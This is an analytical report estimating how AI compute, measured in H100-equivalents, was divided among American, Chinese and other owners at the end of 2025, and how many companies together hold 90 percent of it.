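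Amazon's fleet is more mixed. Network World describes it as split about equally between AMD chips and Amazon's own Trainium chips, but "AMD" appears to be a mistake for "Nvidia". Epoch AI knows of no major purchases of AMD's AI chips by Amazon, which decided against offering them to its cloud customers because demand was weak.

The Trainium part of the fleet is fairly easy to work out from the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon has disclosed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates a Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an H100 at 1,979 trillion:

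$$1.4 \text{ million} \times \frac{1{,}299}{1{,}979} \approx 0.92 \text{ million H100e}$$

That leaves about 1.6 million H100e, mostly Nvidia chips, plus some older Amazon designs. At the end of 2025, about half of the Trainium2 chips were on one campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. The campus held about 700,000 chips, or 470,000 H100e. A second large site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e, and at least one industry analyst says it also runs on Trainium and serves Anthropic.

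Amazon's rank depends heavily on its own disclosure. If Epoch AI had kept its earlier estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, Amazon would have had about 3.2 million H100e, almost enough to match Microsoft. Amazon's total capital spending is the highest of the five, but it doesn't establish the company's rank in compute because a large minority of it goes to warehouses and the rest of the retail business.

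Meta buys more from Nvidia than Amazon does, and it is probably AMD's largest customer for AI chips. It ranks fourth, behind Amazon, only because Amazon also has its own Trainium chips. The order is uncertain because the gap is just 0.2 million H100e and the estimates leave out Meta's own processors and Amazon's newer Trainium3. The top four companies' combined share is 66 percent in either order.

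Meta has no cloud business, so it keeps its chips for its own use. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that about half of them ran recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on services such as Instagram. These systems now use large models built on the same principles as chatbots. Meta shifted sharply towards frontier AI in late 2025 and signed large deals to rent compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

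### Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI

Oracle, the next largest owner after Meta, has less than half as much. Until recently it was a minor buyer. Its capital spending was about $7 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, rose to about $11 billion in 2024, and reached about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, Oracle also took on more leased data-centre capacity in the United States than any other company between November 2023 and January 2025, over 2 gigawatts in total.

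Much of this capacity is for OpenAI. Its Stargate campus in Abilene grew from about 250,000 H100e in September 2025 to about 510,000 by March 2026, so it probably held between a quarter and a half of the compute Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Oracle also rents compute to other AI companies, including ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, though reportedly from data centres outside China.

The Financial Times reported a much larger figure for Abilene in 2025, saying that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for the site. Epoch AI doubts this, because those chips typically cost less than $50,000 each, even with the rest of the server and the networking, so 400,000 of them would cost about $20 billion. The $40 billion may cover a further expansion or other equipment. The phase of the campus meant for the 400,000 chips was still unfinished in April 2026, so it can't have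 added that many to Oracle's holding for 2025.

Nvidia chips provide almost all of CoreWeave's 850,000 H100e, and Blackwells provide most of it. CoreWeave has cited a third-party estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined.

xAI had about 300,000 H100e at Colossus 1 and about 250,000 at Colossus 2 when 2025 ended. That total probably misses some chips that weren't running yet, but correcting it is unlikely to change the ranking. In Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute AI developers use, the upper end for xAI is 700,000 H100e, which is still less than the 811,000 at the bottom of the range for CoreWeave.

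### Why OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the table

OpenAI and Anthropic each used more compute at the end of 2025 than Oracle owned, by Epoch AI's median estimates. They don't appear in the table because their cloud providers own virtually all of that compute. Their main providers (Amazon and Google, in Anthropic's case) already have rows, so adding OpenAI and Anthropic would count the same chips twice. Until it merged into SpaceX, xAI was the only well-known company solely developing AI that owned most of the compute it used.

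At Abilene, for example, Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing hardware, while the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site. As far as Epoch AI knows, neither OpenAI nor Stargate, the joint venture OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, has a stake in the site. The joint venture seemed to be largely defunct by early 2026.

Anthropic could be listed separately in a table for the end of 2026. In March 2026 Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, spoke of supplying it with 1 gigawatt of TPU compute that year. Epoch AI takes this to mean about 600,000 TPUv7 chips, or 10 to 20 percent of the year's TPU production if analysts' forecasts hold. At 2.3 H100e each, they would come to about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. It may be hard to say who owns the chips, because the deal seems to involve a data centre that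 Fluidstack is developing with Anthropic, and Epoch AI describes the project's ownership structure as complicated.

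## How much do ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies own?

At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned about as much AI compute as Oracle. Epoch AI estimates their combined share at just over 5 percent of the world total, or about 1.1 million H100e, but doesn't break it down by company. Any figure for ByteDance, Alibaba (an online retail and cloud company) or Tencent (which owns the messaging app WeChat) has to come from an estimate based on the company's spending. These rough estimates suggest that none of the three owned more than about 2 percent of the world's compute.

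### What makes up the 5 percent

Huawei made more than 60 percent of this compute, and nearly all the rest is Nvidia hardware that Chinese companies bought through official channels.

| Chips | Number | H100e | Part of the Chinese total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 44% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 18% |
| Nvidia, official sales since 2022 | several models | 400,000 | 36% |
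| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 22,000 | 2% |
| Total | | 1.12 million | 100% |

The Huawei and AMD figures come from Epoch AI, as quoted in the first of two articles titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

The Nvidia row covers several models because Nvidia kept redesigning its chips to stay within American export rules. Chinese companies could buy A100s until the United States restricted them in October 2022. Nvidia then offered the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast as the originals but exchange data with other chips more slowly. A new rule blocked those a year later, so Nvidia brought out the H20, which has about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of an H200. Chinese companies bought around 1.5 million H20s before the United States began requiring licences for them in April 2025.

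Chinese companies paid almost $18 billion for 1.5 million H20s, which amount to only about 220,000 H100e. That is roughly $80,000 per H100e, nearly three times the average price of a Hopper chip in 2024. The H20's memory helps explain the price. The chip has a lot of fast memory for its arithmetic power, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. Measuring in H100e therefore probably understates the usefulness of China's H20s. It probably overstates that of its Huawei chips, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and gets less work out of each chip. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made, which it acknowledges may not be correct.

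Epoch AI doesn't divide China's total by company because almost all its evidence is national totals. For the American owners, it could use Nvidia's remarks about its largest customers and analysts' estimates of their purchases. For China, it has Nvidia's revenue from the country or from its China-only chips, AMD's disclosure of $390 million in MI308X sales there in 2025, and an estimate of all the Ascend chips Huawei shipped. None of these figures identifies a buyer, and Epoch AI has left the breakdown for future work. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, "China" means companies based in mainland China and doesn't imply that the government owns the chips.

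The total leaves out smaller Chinese chip makers because its source, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk counts nine more Chinese makers, whose chips add up to about 204,000 H100e. The largest, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but each has only about 15 percent of an H100's rated computing power, so they come to about 70,500 H100e.

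### Smuggled Nvidia chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China in 2024 and 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch AI made separate estimates of the chips leaving the legal supply chain and the chips reaching buyers in China, then combined the two.

At the export end, it listed every allegation it could find in indictments and press investigations. These cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that computing power. In one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on towards China. The only deliveries to China that the prosecutors put a value on were worth about $510 million, but they also say that most of the servers the front company ordered ended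 up there. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, and nobody has shown where the other 50,000 are.

Epoch AI discounts these cases because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. To account for undetected smuggling, it guesses that about 25 percent of smuggling is detected, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This guess affects the result more than any other input. For every 100,000 H100e of known smuggling, the true total would be 125,000 at the 80 percent rate and 1 million at the 10 percent rate. The median estimate from this method is about 530,000 H100e.

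For its estimate from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in smuggled chips by the number of chips each one sells. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for that year, each selling 200 to 12,000 chips. It raised the upper limit for the months after the H20 restriction, when a single seller reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware. Some buyers presumably import chips without a dealer, so Epoch AI scaled the result up and got a median of about 700,000 H100e. The method comes from a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

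The estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 are close, but that is only mildly reassuring because some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence and both models rest on guesses with wide ranges. Trade records give some separate support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e, though it may include servers from the cases already on the list.

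Adding the median estimate gives Chinese owners about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 percent of the world total. The low and high estimates would give them 7 and 14 percent. The world total stays the same because Nvidia's sales already include these chips. They move from "Other" to China, which slightly reduces the compute attributed to the unnamed owners who matter for N90. Customs and production data, which show where chips ended up but not who owns them, put about 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022 in China.

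The smuggled chips probably didn't all go to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. One broker described a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, and another said that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Epoch AI says it doesn't know how much the buyers of smuggled chips overlap with the official customers.

### Why ChinaTalk's total is more than twice as large

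ChinaTalk arrives at about 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, though its own follow-up article quotes the figure as 2.7 million. The difference from Epoch AI's 1.12 million is mostly a difference in what each counts, as the components show (in H100e):

| Component | Epoch AI's ownership total | ChinaTalk's count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | 701,000 | 0 |
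| Official Nvidia and AMD sales | 422,000 | 463,000 | 41,000 |
| Other Chinese chips | left out | 204,000 | 204,000 |
| Smuggled chips | left out | 452,000 | 452,000 |
| Foreign cloud capacity | under its foreign owner | 1,026,000 | 1,026,000 |
| Total | 1.12 million | 2.85 million | 1.72 million |

Foreign cloud capacity explains 60 percent of the gap and smuggling 26 percent. Without foreign cloud capacity, ChinaTalk's count falls to about 1.8 million H100e, the same as Epoch AI's figure with smuggled chips included. ChinaTalk assumes less smuggling but includes the smaller Chinese chip makers, and the two differences cancel out.

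Renting chips abroad is legal under American rules, and it lets Chinese companies use chips they aren't allowed to buy. The largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Most of the chips in the estimate are already counted under Oracle or another foreign company, so adding them to China's total would count them twice. Chinese companies may own some of the million, though, because ChinaTalk also includes Southeast Asian projects by Alibaba and Tencent and describes the clusters as built by Chinese entities. If Alibaba owns the chips in some of these clusters, a count by owner should credit them to Alibaba.

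The size of the rented fleet is very uncertain. ChinaTalk combined a range for each known cluster with a multiplier for undiscovered ones, and estimated 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, added up press reports and got about 670,000. Her upper bound is 9 million, which is her estimate of all the compute that was available for commercial rent, but she thinks the true figure is likely to be near the bottom of her range if the reports are accurate.

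ChinaTalk tried to check its total from the other direction, by asking how much compute China's AI services need. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimates that chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems, surveillance and everything else that runs finished models would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. He assumes that installed chips of this kind work 55 percent of the time, and adds 128,000 H100e for training new models. Then he divides by 20 percent, his estimate of how much of China's whole fleet is operating at any moment:

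$$\frac{237{,}000}{0.55} + 128{,}000 \approx 559{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{559{,}000}{0.20} \approx 2.8 \text{ million}$$

This matches the supply-side figure almost exactly, and the two authors didn't compare numbers until they had finished. But the calculation seems to count idle time twice. The 559,000 already includes chips that sit idle 45 percent of the time, and training chips that run for only four months a year. If 20 percent is the share of chips working at a given moment, it should apply only to the chips that are working. Those would be the 237,000, plus an average of about 34,000 for training (298 million chip-hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year):

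$$\frac{237{,}000 + 34{,}000}{0.20} \approx 1.4 \text{ million}$$

The 20 percent could instead mean the share of chips in service at all, in which case the 2.8 million figure would hold, but four fifths of China's AI chips would then be in storage or waiting for power. That is hard to believe of a country short of compute. 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動AI投資大加碼 今年資本支出將達9,300億元*, a Taiwanese news report, says the Chinese developer Zhipu raised its prices three times and still could not meet demand. Corvino acknowledges that the 20 percent is uncertain. At 10 percent his total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

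A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's first article pointed to another possible check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That is about 1.6 million H100e if the figure counts 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit ones. Both are well below 2.8 million, although an official count might leave out capacity abroad.

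### ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent

Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all placed large orders for Nvidia's chips, and estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024. It isn't clear from this how the three companies divided the H20s among themselves. Capital spending figures exist for each company, but they are a poorer guide to chips than orders would be.

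ByteDance spent about $25 billion in 2025, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*. (The $89 billion in the title is in Singapore dollars.) Tencent spent 79.2 billion yuan (about $11 billion) in 2025, and Alibaba spent 126 billion yuan ($18 billion) in the year to March 2026.

The next question is how much of that money went on AI chips. ByteDance's first budget for 2026 was 160 billion yuan, and about half of it was for advanced chips, according to Tech Digest's *TikTok parent company targets $23 billion AI spend* (2026). Suppose half is right for all three companies in 2025 as well:

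$$\text{H100e bought in a year} = \frac{\text{capital spending} \times 0.5}{\text{price per H100e}}$$

The H20 cost $80,000 per H100e. Huawei's hardware may be cheaper. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, a 2026 chip with half the arithmetic power of an H100, or about $40,000 per H100e.

| Company | Half of a year's capital spending | H100e this would buy | Rough range for the holding at the end of 2025 | Share of world total |
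|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $12.5 billion | 156,000–312,000 | 150,000–400,000 | 0.8–2% |
| Alibaba | $9 billion | 113,000–225,000 | 100,000–300,000 | 0.5–1.5% |
| Tencent | $5.7 billion | 71,000–141,000 | 50,000–200,000 | 0.3–1% |

The ranges for the holdings are wider than the formula's results because the formula uses only one year's spending. Chips bought from 2022 to 2024 would raise the true figures, while spending on buildings, ordinary servers and sites outside China would lower them. Tencent's figure could be especially low, since it promised to at least double its AI investment to more than 36 billion yuan in 2026. If it invested about 18 billion yuan in 2025 and spent all of it on chips, it would have bought only 32,000 to 64,000 H100e that year.

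These estimates are very weak. They rest on one company's budget split for a different year, and on the prices of one chip that was restricted and another that hadn't yet shipped. They also assume that the companies could buy all the chips they could afford, but H20 sales stopped in April 2025, and after the United States allowed them again in July, Beijing restricted imports. Even the order of ByteDance and Alibaba is uncertain, because Alibaba may have kept many of its T-Head chips. The main point in the estimates' favor is that they fit the national total. By the formula, the three companies bought between 340,000 and 680,000 H100e, or 30 to 60 percent of the official 1.12 million. The top ends of the three wider ranges add up to 900,000, which would leave very little for everyone else in China, so they can't all be right.

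Even at the top of its range, ByteDance owns less compute than xAI, which owns 550,000 H100e. Including rented capacity would change the comparison, since ByteDance may well use more compute abroad than it owns at home.

ByteDance, at least, plans to spend much more in 2026. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported in May that the company had increased its budget and would spend a larger share of it on Chinese chips. The new budget was more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. Part of the increase covers higher memory prices, and some of ByteDance's expansion is abroad, including a $25 billion project in Thailand. The Straits Times later reported that ByteDance was discussing spending as much as $70 billion for the year, though the newspaper's sources warned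 that the plan could change every quarter.

Alibaba and Tencent are moving more slowly. 聯合新聞網 reports that Alibaba plans to spend 380 to 480 billion yuan from 2025 to 2027, with about 70 percent of its chips coming from Chinese makers. Analysts expect Tencent to spend 90 to 100 billion yuan in 2026.

One analyst told The Straits Times that the gap with American companies is narrower than these figures suggest, because building data centres costs less in China. Land, labour and electricity may cost less there, but Nvidia's H20 didn't, at least by rated power.

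### Baidu, Huawei and the telecom operators

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, probably owns less than Tencent. The industry expects Baidu to spend about 40 billion yuan in 2026, half of what Tencent spent in 2025. By the same formula, that would buy 36,000 to 71,000 H100e. Baidu also designs its own Kunlun chips, but ChinaTalk estimates that all those sold so far total 25,800 H100e, and some went to other companies.

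Huawei owns AI data centres and also makes chips for those of other companies. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one in Inner Mongolia that had about 19,000 H100e running at the end of 2025. It had grown to 81,000 by August 2026, after two more buildings opened. Huawei has at least one other large campus, at Wuhu, so it may now own as much compute as Tencent did at the end of 2025. Horinger is still small by American standards, with about 7 percent of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2.

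Neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk gives a figure for any of China's state telecom operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom). Their capital budgets are a poor guide to how much compute they own because so much of the money goes into phone networks. The 1.12 million H100e already includes any Ascend chips they own. If ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent hold 30 to 60 percent of that, other Chinese owners have 440,000 to 780,000 H100e, so one or even two of the operators could own as much as Tencent.

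### Huawei's output and the H200 in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would amount to 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's production in the same year. Huawei's output would equal almost 80 percent of the compute that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025, but they won't receive all of it by the end of 2026.

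Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor, and Chinese factories still produce very little of it. Half of the 1.5 million chips are therefore a version that probably uses slower memory from a Chinese supplier. About another third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or got from smugglers. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026.

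Legal imports from Nvidia could have added more. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would approve sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever allowed China to buy. An H200 is rated at about one H100e, nearly seven times the computing power of an H20. ByteDance was reportedly planning a trial order of 20,000. Ferra.ru's *ByteDance потратит около 14 млрд долларов на ИИ-ускорители Nvidia за год* (2026) reported much larger purchases. It said ByteDance would spend 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips during the year, more than its initial budget for advanced chips from all manufacturers.

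Nvidia had received licences for the H200 but had shipped none by the end of January 2026. ChinaTalk later left the chip out of its count because the orders were unconfirmed and seemed to be stuck with regulators. Licences reportedly allow each customer no more than 75,000 chips, according to King. If ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all bought the maximum, they would gain a total of 225,000 H100e, about a quarter of what Huawei expects to make in 2026.

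## How many companies does it take to reach 90 percent?

It takes at least 12 companies, and more likely between 25 and 50, to reach 90 percent of the world's AI compute. The exact number is unknown because the owners with published estimates together hold less than 90 percent. The seven largest American owners hold 78.5 percent. Counting all of China's compute as if it belonged to one company brings the total to 84 percent.

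| Owners | Holding (million H100e) | Running total | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven American companies | 15.7 | 15.7 | 78.5% |
| All Chinese companies together | 1.1 | 16.8 | 84% |
| "Other" | 3.2 | 20.0 | 100% |

### What is in "Other"

The "Other" category holds about 3.2 million H100e, or 16 percent of the world total. A single company with that much compute would rank third, just behind Microsoft. Most of it is Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI describes this Nvidia portion as roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute in the world. Before the April 2026 correction, which removed Oracle's double-counted chips, "Other" would have come to about 4.2 million H100e, so earlier charts show the category as about a third larger.

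Neoclouds are probably the most important owners in this group, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Government-backed projects outside the United States, which Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI", are another large part. Sales to them made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, or roughly $29 billion. At $20,000 to $28,000 per H100e, roughly the price of Blackwell systems and Hopper chips, that would buy 1.0 to 1.5 million H100e, between a third and a half of "Other". But many of these projects belong to neoclouds, so the two groups overlap. Nvidia says the demand comes mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

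The 660,000 or so H100e that smugglers took to China are also in "Other" and make up a fifth of it.

### Why the count can't be lower than 12

Ninety percent of 20 million H100e is 18 million. The seven American companies own 15.7 million, so 2.3 million are missing. If no other company owns more than xAI's 0.55 million, the number of extra companies is at least

$$\frac{2.3}{0.55} \approx 4.2$$

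which means five, since four aren't enough. N90 is therefore at least 12. Starting from Epoch AI's rounded figure of 71 percent for the five hyperscalers leaves 2.4 million missing, and the answer is still five.

The weak point is the assumption that xAI is the seventh-largest owner, which nobody has shown. An overlooked company with 1 million H100e would lower the minimum to 11. Epoch AI doesn't know of any large data centre that Nvidia owns, though Nvidia is the obvious candidate because it makes the chips and trains its own AI models. Its researchers use neocloud capacity for at least some of their work, and its cloud business reportedly rents from Oracle and neoclouds.

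The true number is probably well above 12, because the five extra companies would have to own an average of 460,000 H100e each, and even the highest estimate for ByteDance is 400,000. Suppose ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are all at the top of their ranges (400,000, 300,000 and 200,000), although that would leave very little for the rest of China. The ten companies would then own 16.6 million H100e, still 1.4 million short. If no other company owns more than 200,000, closing the gap takes at least seven more, so N90 is at least 17.

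### Two illustrations of the likely count

A more realistic count needs a middle estimate for the Chinese companies and a guess about the size of all the other owners. The midpoints of the spending estimates are 234,000 H100e for ByteDance, 169,000 for Alibaba and 106,000 for Tencent, which add up to about 0.51 million, or 45 percent of the Chinese total. With these midpoints, ten companies own 16.2 million H100e, or 81 percent of the world's compute, which is 1.8 million short of 90 percent.

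The remaining owners might be about as big as Tesla, which told investors that it had 120,000 H100e of training capacity at the end of September 2025. Epoch AI uses that figure as reported because Tesla doesn't explain how it converts its chips into H100-equivalents. The figure probably covers most of Tesla's data-centre compute, since its cars do most of their driving calculations on their own chips. N90 would be 25 if the other owners were all as big as Tesla, and 46 if they averaged 50,000 H100e.

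| Average size of the remaining owners | Companies needed after the first ten | N90 | N90 across the range for the three Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 H100e | 15 | 25 | 24–26 |
| 50,000 H100e | 36 | 46 | 43–50 |

These are illustrations rather than measurements, but they show that the count depends much more on the size of the owners in the tail than on the split of compute within China. Moving the three Chinese companies from the bottom of their combined range to the top changes the count by two in the first case and seven in the second. Shrinking the typical tail owner from 120,000 to 50,000 adds 21 companies.

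### How big are the remaining owners?

Public lists of AI clusters contain few owners close to Tesla's size. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) collects company disclosures, official supercomputer lists and outside estimates of Nvidia clusters up to 1 July 2026. The table shows some of the largest running sites it mentions that don't belong to any of the seven American companies. The last column counts a Hopper chip as one H100e and a Blackwell chip as 2.5.

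| Site | Nvidia chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Cortex | listed in H100-equivalents | 66,000 |
| Bruno, the French cluster of the AI developer Mistral | 13,800 Blackwell | 34,500 |
| Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud, Munich | 10,000 Blackwell | 25,000 |
| Voltage Park, a cloud company | 24,000 Hopper | 24,000 |
| JUPITER, a German supercomputer | 23,536 Hopper | 23,500 |
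| SoftBank's SuperPOD | 4,000 Blackwell | 10,000 |
| Naver Cloud, South Korea | 4,000 Blackwell | 10,000 |

The six sites below Tesla's total 127,000 H100e, barely more than Tesla's whole fleet. On this evidence, even an average of 50,000 looks high.

But a company may have more compute than a single site holds. Cortex has only a little over half of the compute Tesla disclosed for the whole company. If the other sites held the same fraction of their owners' total compute, those owners would have between 18,000 and 63,000 H100e each.

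The list also misses most of the world's chips. It includes about 461,000 running Hoppers, roughly one in nine of the 4 million Nvidia had sold outside China by late 2025. Government supercomputers are easy to find because their operators publish exact numbers, which most private clouds don't do. Air Street Press itself warns that private fleets are harder to observe and much larger than the national machines.

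Some of the chips also arrived too late to count, such as those in Bruno, which only started running in 2026. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a list from July can differ considerably from the situation the previous December.

The largest projects outside the seven American companies are mostly still plans. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN has announced up to 600,000 Blackwell chips, or 1.5 million H100e, which is more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Nscale has promised Microsoft 200,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100e. Air Street Press tracks projects of this type, including some for the seven, and just under 5 percent of the chips were running by July 2026. HUMAIN and Nscale may become important owners, but their orders can't fill the gap in a count for the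 end of 2025.

### The neoclouds

The biggest gap in the public lists is the large neoclouds that rank below CoreWeave. SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* names Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda as the other "giants", followed by a couple of dozen smaller clouds. It puts the largest at well over 100,000 H100e each, but that includes capacity planned for the next few years. ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026), which covers the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, names Fluidstack, Together AI and Nscale among the fast-growing second-tier companies. But growth in cloud revenue doesn't show whether a company owns its chips or rents them.

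Nebius and Lambda each earn a fairly small fraction of what CoreWeave does, according to Epoch AI. A tenth of CoreWeave's compute would be 85,000 H100e and a fifth would be 170,000, so Tesla's 120,000 is a reasonable guess for each. Crusoe's compute is harder to estimate because figures for what it owns outright aren't easy to find. It develops huge data centres, but Oracle owns the chips at its best-known site, in Abilene.

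CoreWeave claims to be larger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is true of computing power, those fifteen own less than 852,000 H100e in total, an average of under 57,000 each. If Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda had 120,000 each, the other twelve would average at most 41,000. However, the claim rests on an outside estimate that may have compared revenue or electrical capacity rather than chips, and CoreWeave has an interest in looking dominant.

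It also doesn't fit well with Epoch AI's suggestion that neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia compute in "Other", which would be more than 1.5 million H100e. If the next fifteen have less than 0.85 million, at least 0.65 million would have to belong to even smaller American and European clouds or to clouds elsewhere.

Asia is a likely place to find some of it. Nvidia found about 86,000 GPUs at the sites of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. These would equal about 86,000 H100e if they were all Hoppers and 215,000 if they were all Blackwells. Megaspeed could have more compute than Tesla, yet it appears in no ranking of the world's compute owners, and other companies like it may be missing too.

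All this suggests that an average of 120,000 is too high for the companies needed to reach 90 percent. The first ten companies, plus Tesla, Megaspeed (at about 150,000 H100e) and all fifteen neoclouds (at the upper limit that CoreWeave's claim allows), make 27 companies that own 17.3 million H100e, or just under 87 percent. Another 0.7 million would have to come from Chinese telecom operators, more Asian clouds, banks, laboratories and other owners. That would take seven owners averaging 100,000 H100e, for a total of 34 companies, or fourteen averaging 50,000, for a total of 41. The true N90 could be a little lower, because some of the fifteen neoclouds may be so small that larger owners elsewhere should be counted before them.

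### Reaching 80, 95 and 99 percent

The seven American companies are 0.3 million H100e short of 80 percent. ByteDance and Alibaba together cover the gap at their middle estimates, so N80 is 9. It would be 8 if ByteDance is near the top of its range, or 10 if both ByteDance and Alibaba are near the bottom of theirs.

Higher targets depend on how quickly the owners get smaller. Giving every remaining owner the same 120,000 or 50,000 H100e is unrealistic here, because the tail must include some very small companies. A better illustration starts with an owner of Tesla's size and makes each one after it slightly smaller. After the first ten companies, 3.79 million H100e remain. For the sizes to add up to that amount, each owner must be about 3.2 percent smaller than the one before, and after $k$ more companies the uncounted compute, in millions of H100e, is

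$$R(k) = 3.79 \times 0.9683^{\,k}$$

To reach 90 percent, $R$ must fall to 2 million. That takes 20 more companies, so N90 is 30. The last column shows the results of the same calculation for the other targets.

| Target | All remaining owners at 120,000 H100e | All at 50,000 | Sizes shrinking from 120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 90% | 25 | 46 | 30 |
| 95% | 34 | 66 | 52 |
| 99% | 40 | 82 | 102 |

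Past 90 percent, it takes about 22 more companies to halve the compute that is still uncounted. The first 22 or so bring the total to 95 percent, the next 22 to 97.5, and another 22 to 98.75. Going from 90 to 99 percent, the range Buterin gives for the soft pause, more than triples the number of companies, from 30 to 102.

The number of companies needed to add each percentage point must rise somewhat, because the curve counts the largest owners first. One percentage point of world compute is 200,000 H100e. Google owns 25 percent of the total, xAI almost 3 percent, ByteDance a little over 1 percent, and Tesla about half a percent. A cloud company with 50,000 H100e owns a quarter of a percent.

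The count for 99 percent could be far higher than 102, because some buyers of smuggled chips ordered only a few hundred. If half of the 660,000 smuggled H100e belonged to companies that each made a single order of 300 chips, worth about 540 H100e, there would be roughly 600 such companies, with 1.65 percent of the world's compute between them. Even if they were the smallest owners in the world, about 240 of them would have to be counted to reach 99 percent, because only 1 percent of the world's compute could be left out.

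## How far does the count move if the estimates are wrong?

The count depends far more on who got the chips than on how many chips there are. If Google has a million H100e more in TPUs than Epoch AI estimates, the number of companies needed to reach 90 percent barely changes. If a million H100e of Nvidia chips credited to Microsoft really belong to small cloud companies, the number rises by 9, or by 20 if those companies are very small.

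### Why errors in the total mostly cancel

Let $W$ be the world's compute and $T$ the combined compute of ten companies (the seven American ones, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent), both in millions of H100e. To reach 90 percent, smaller owners have to supply the gap:

$$G = 0.9\,W - T$$

With $W = 20$ and $T = 16.2$, the gap is 1.8 million H100e, which gives the earlier counts of 25 companies if the smaller owners have 120,000 H100e each and 46 if they have 50,000. Now suppose the estimates are off by a million H100e. The effect on the gap depends on where the error is:

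- If Google has a million more than estimated, $W$ and $T$ both rise by 1, and the gap shrinks by only 0.1 million.
- If the small owners have a million that nobody counted, $W$ rises and $T$ doesn't, so the gap grows by 0.9 million.
- If a million credited to small owners really belongs to Microsoft, $W$ stays the same and $T$ rises by 1, so the gap shrinks by the full million.
- If a million credited to Amazon really belongs to Google, the gap doesn't change at all.

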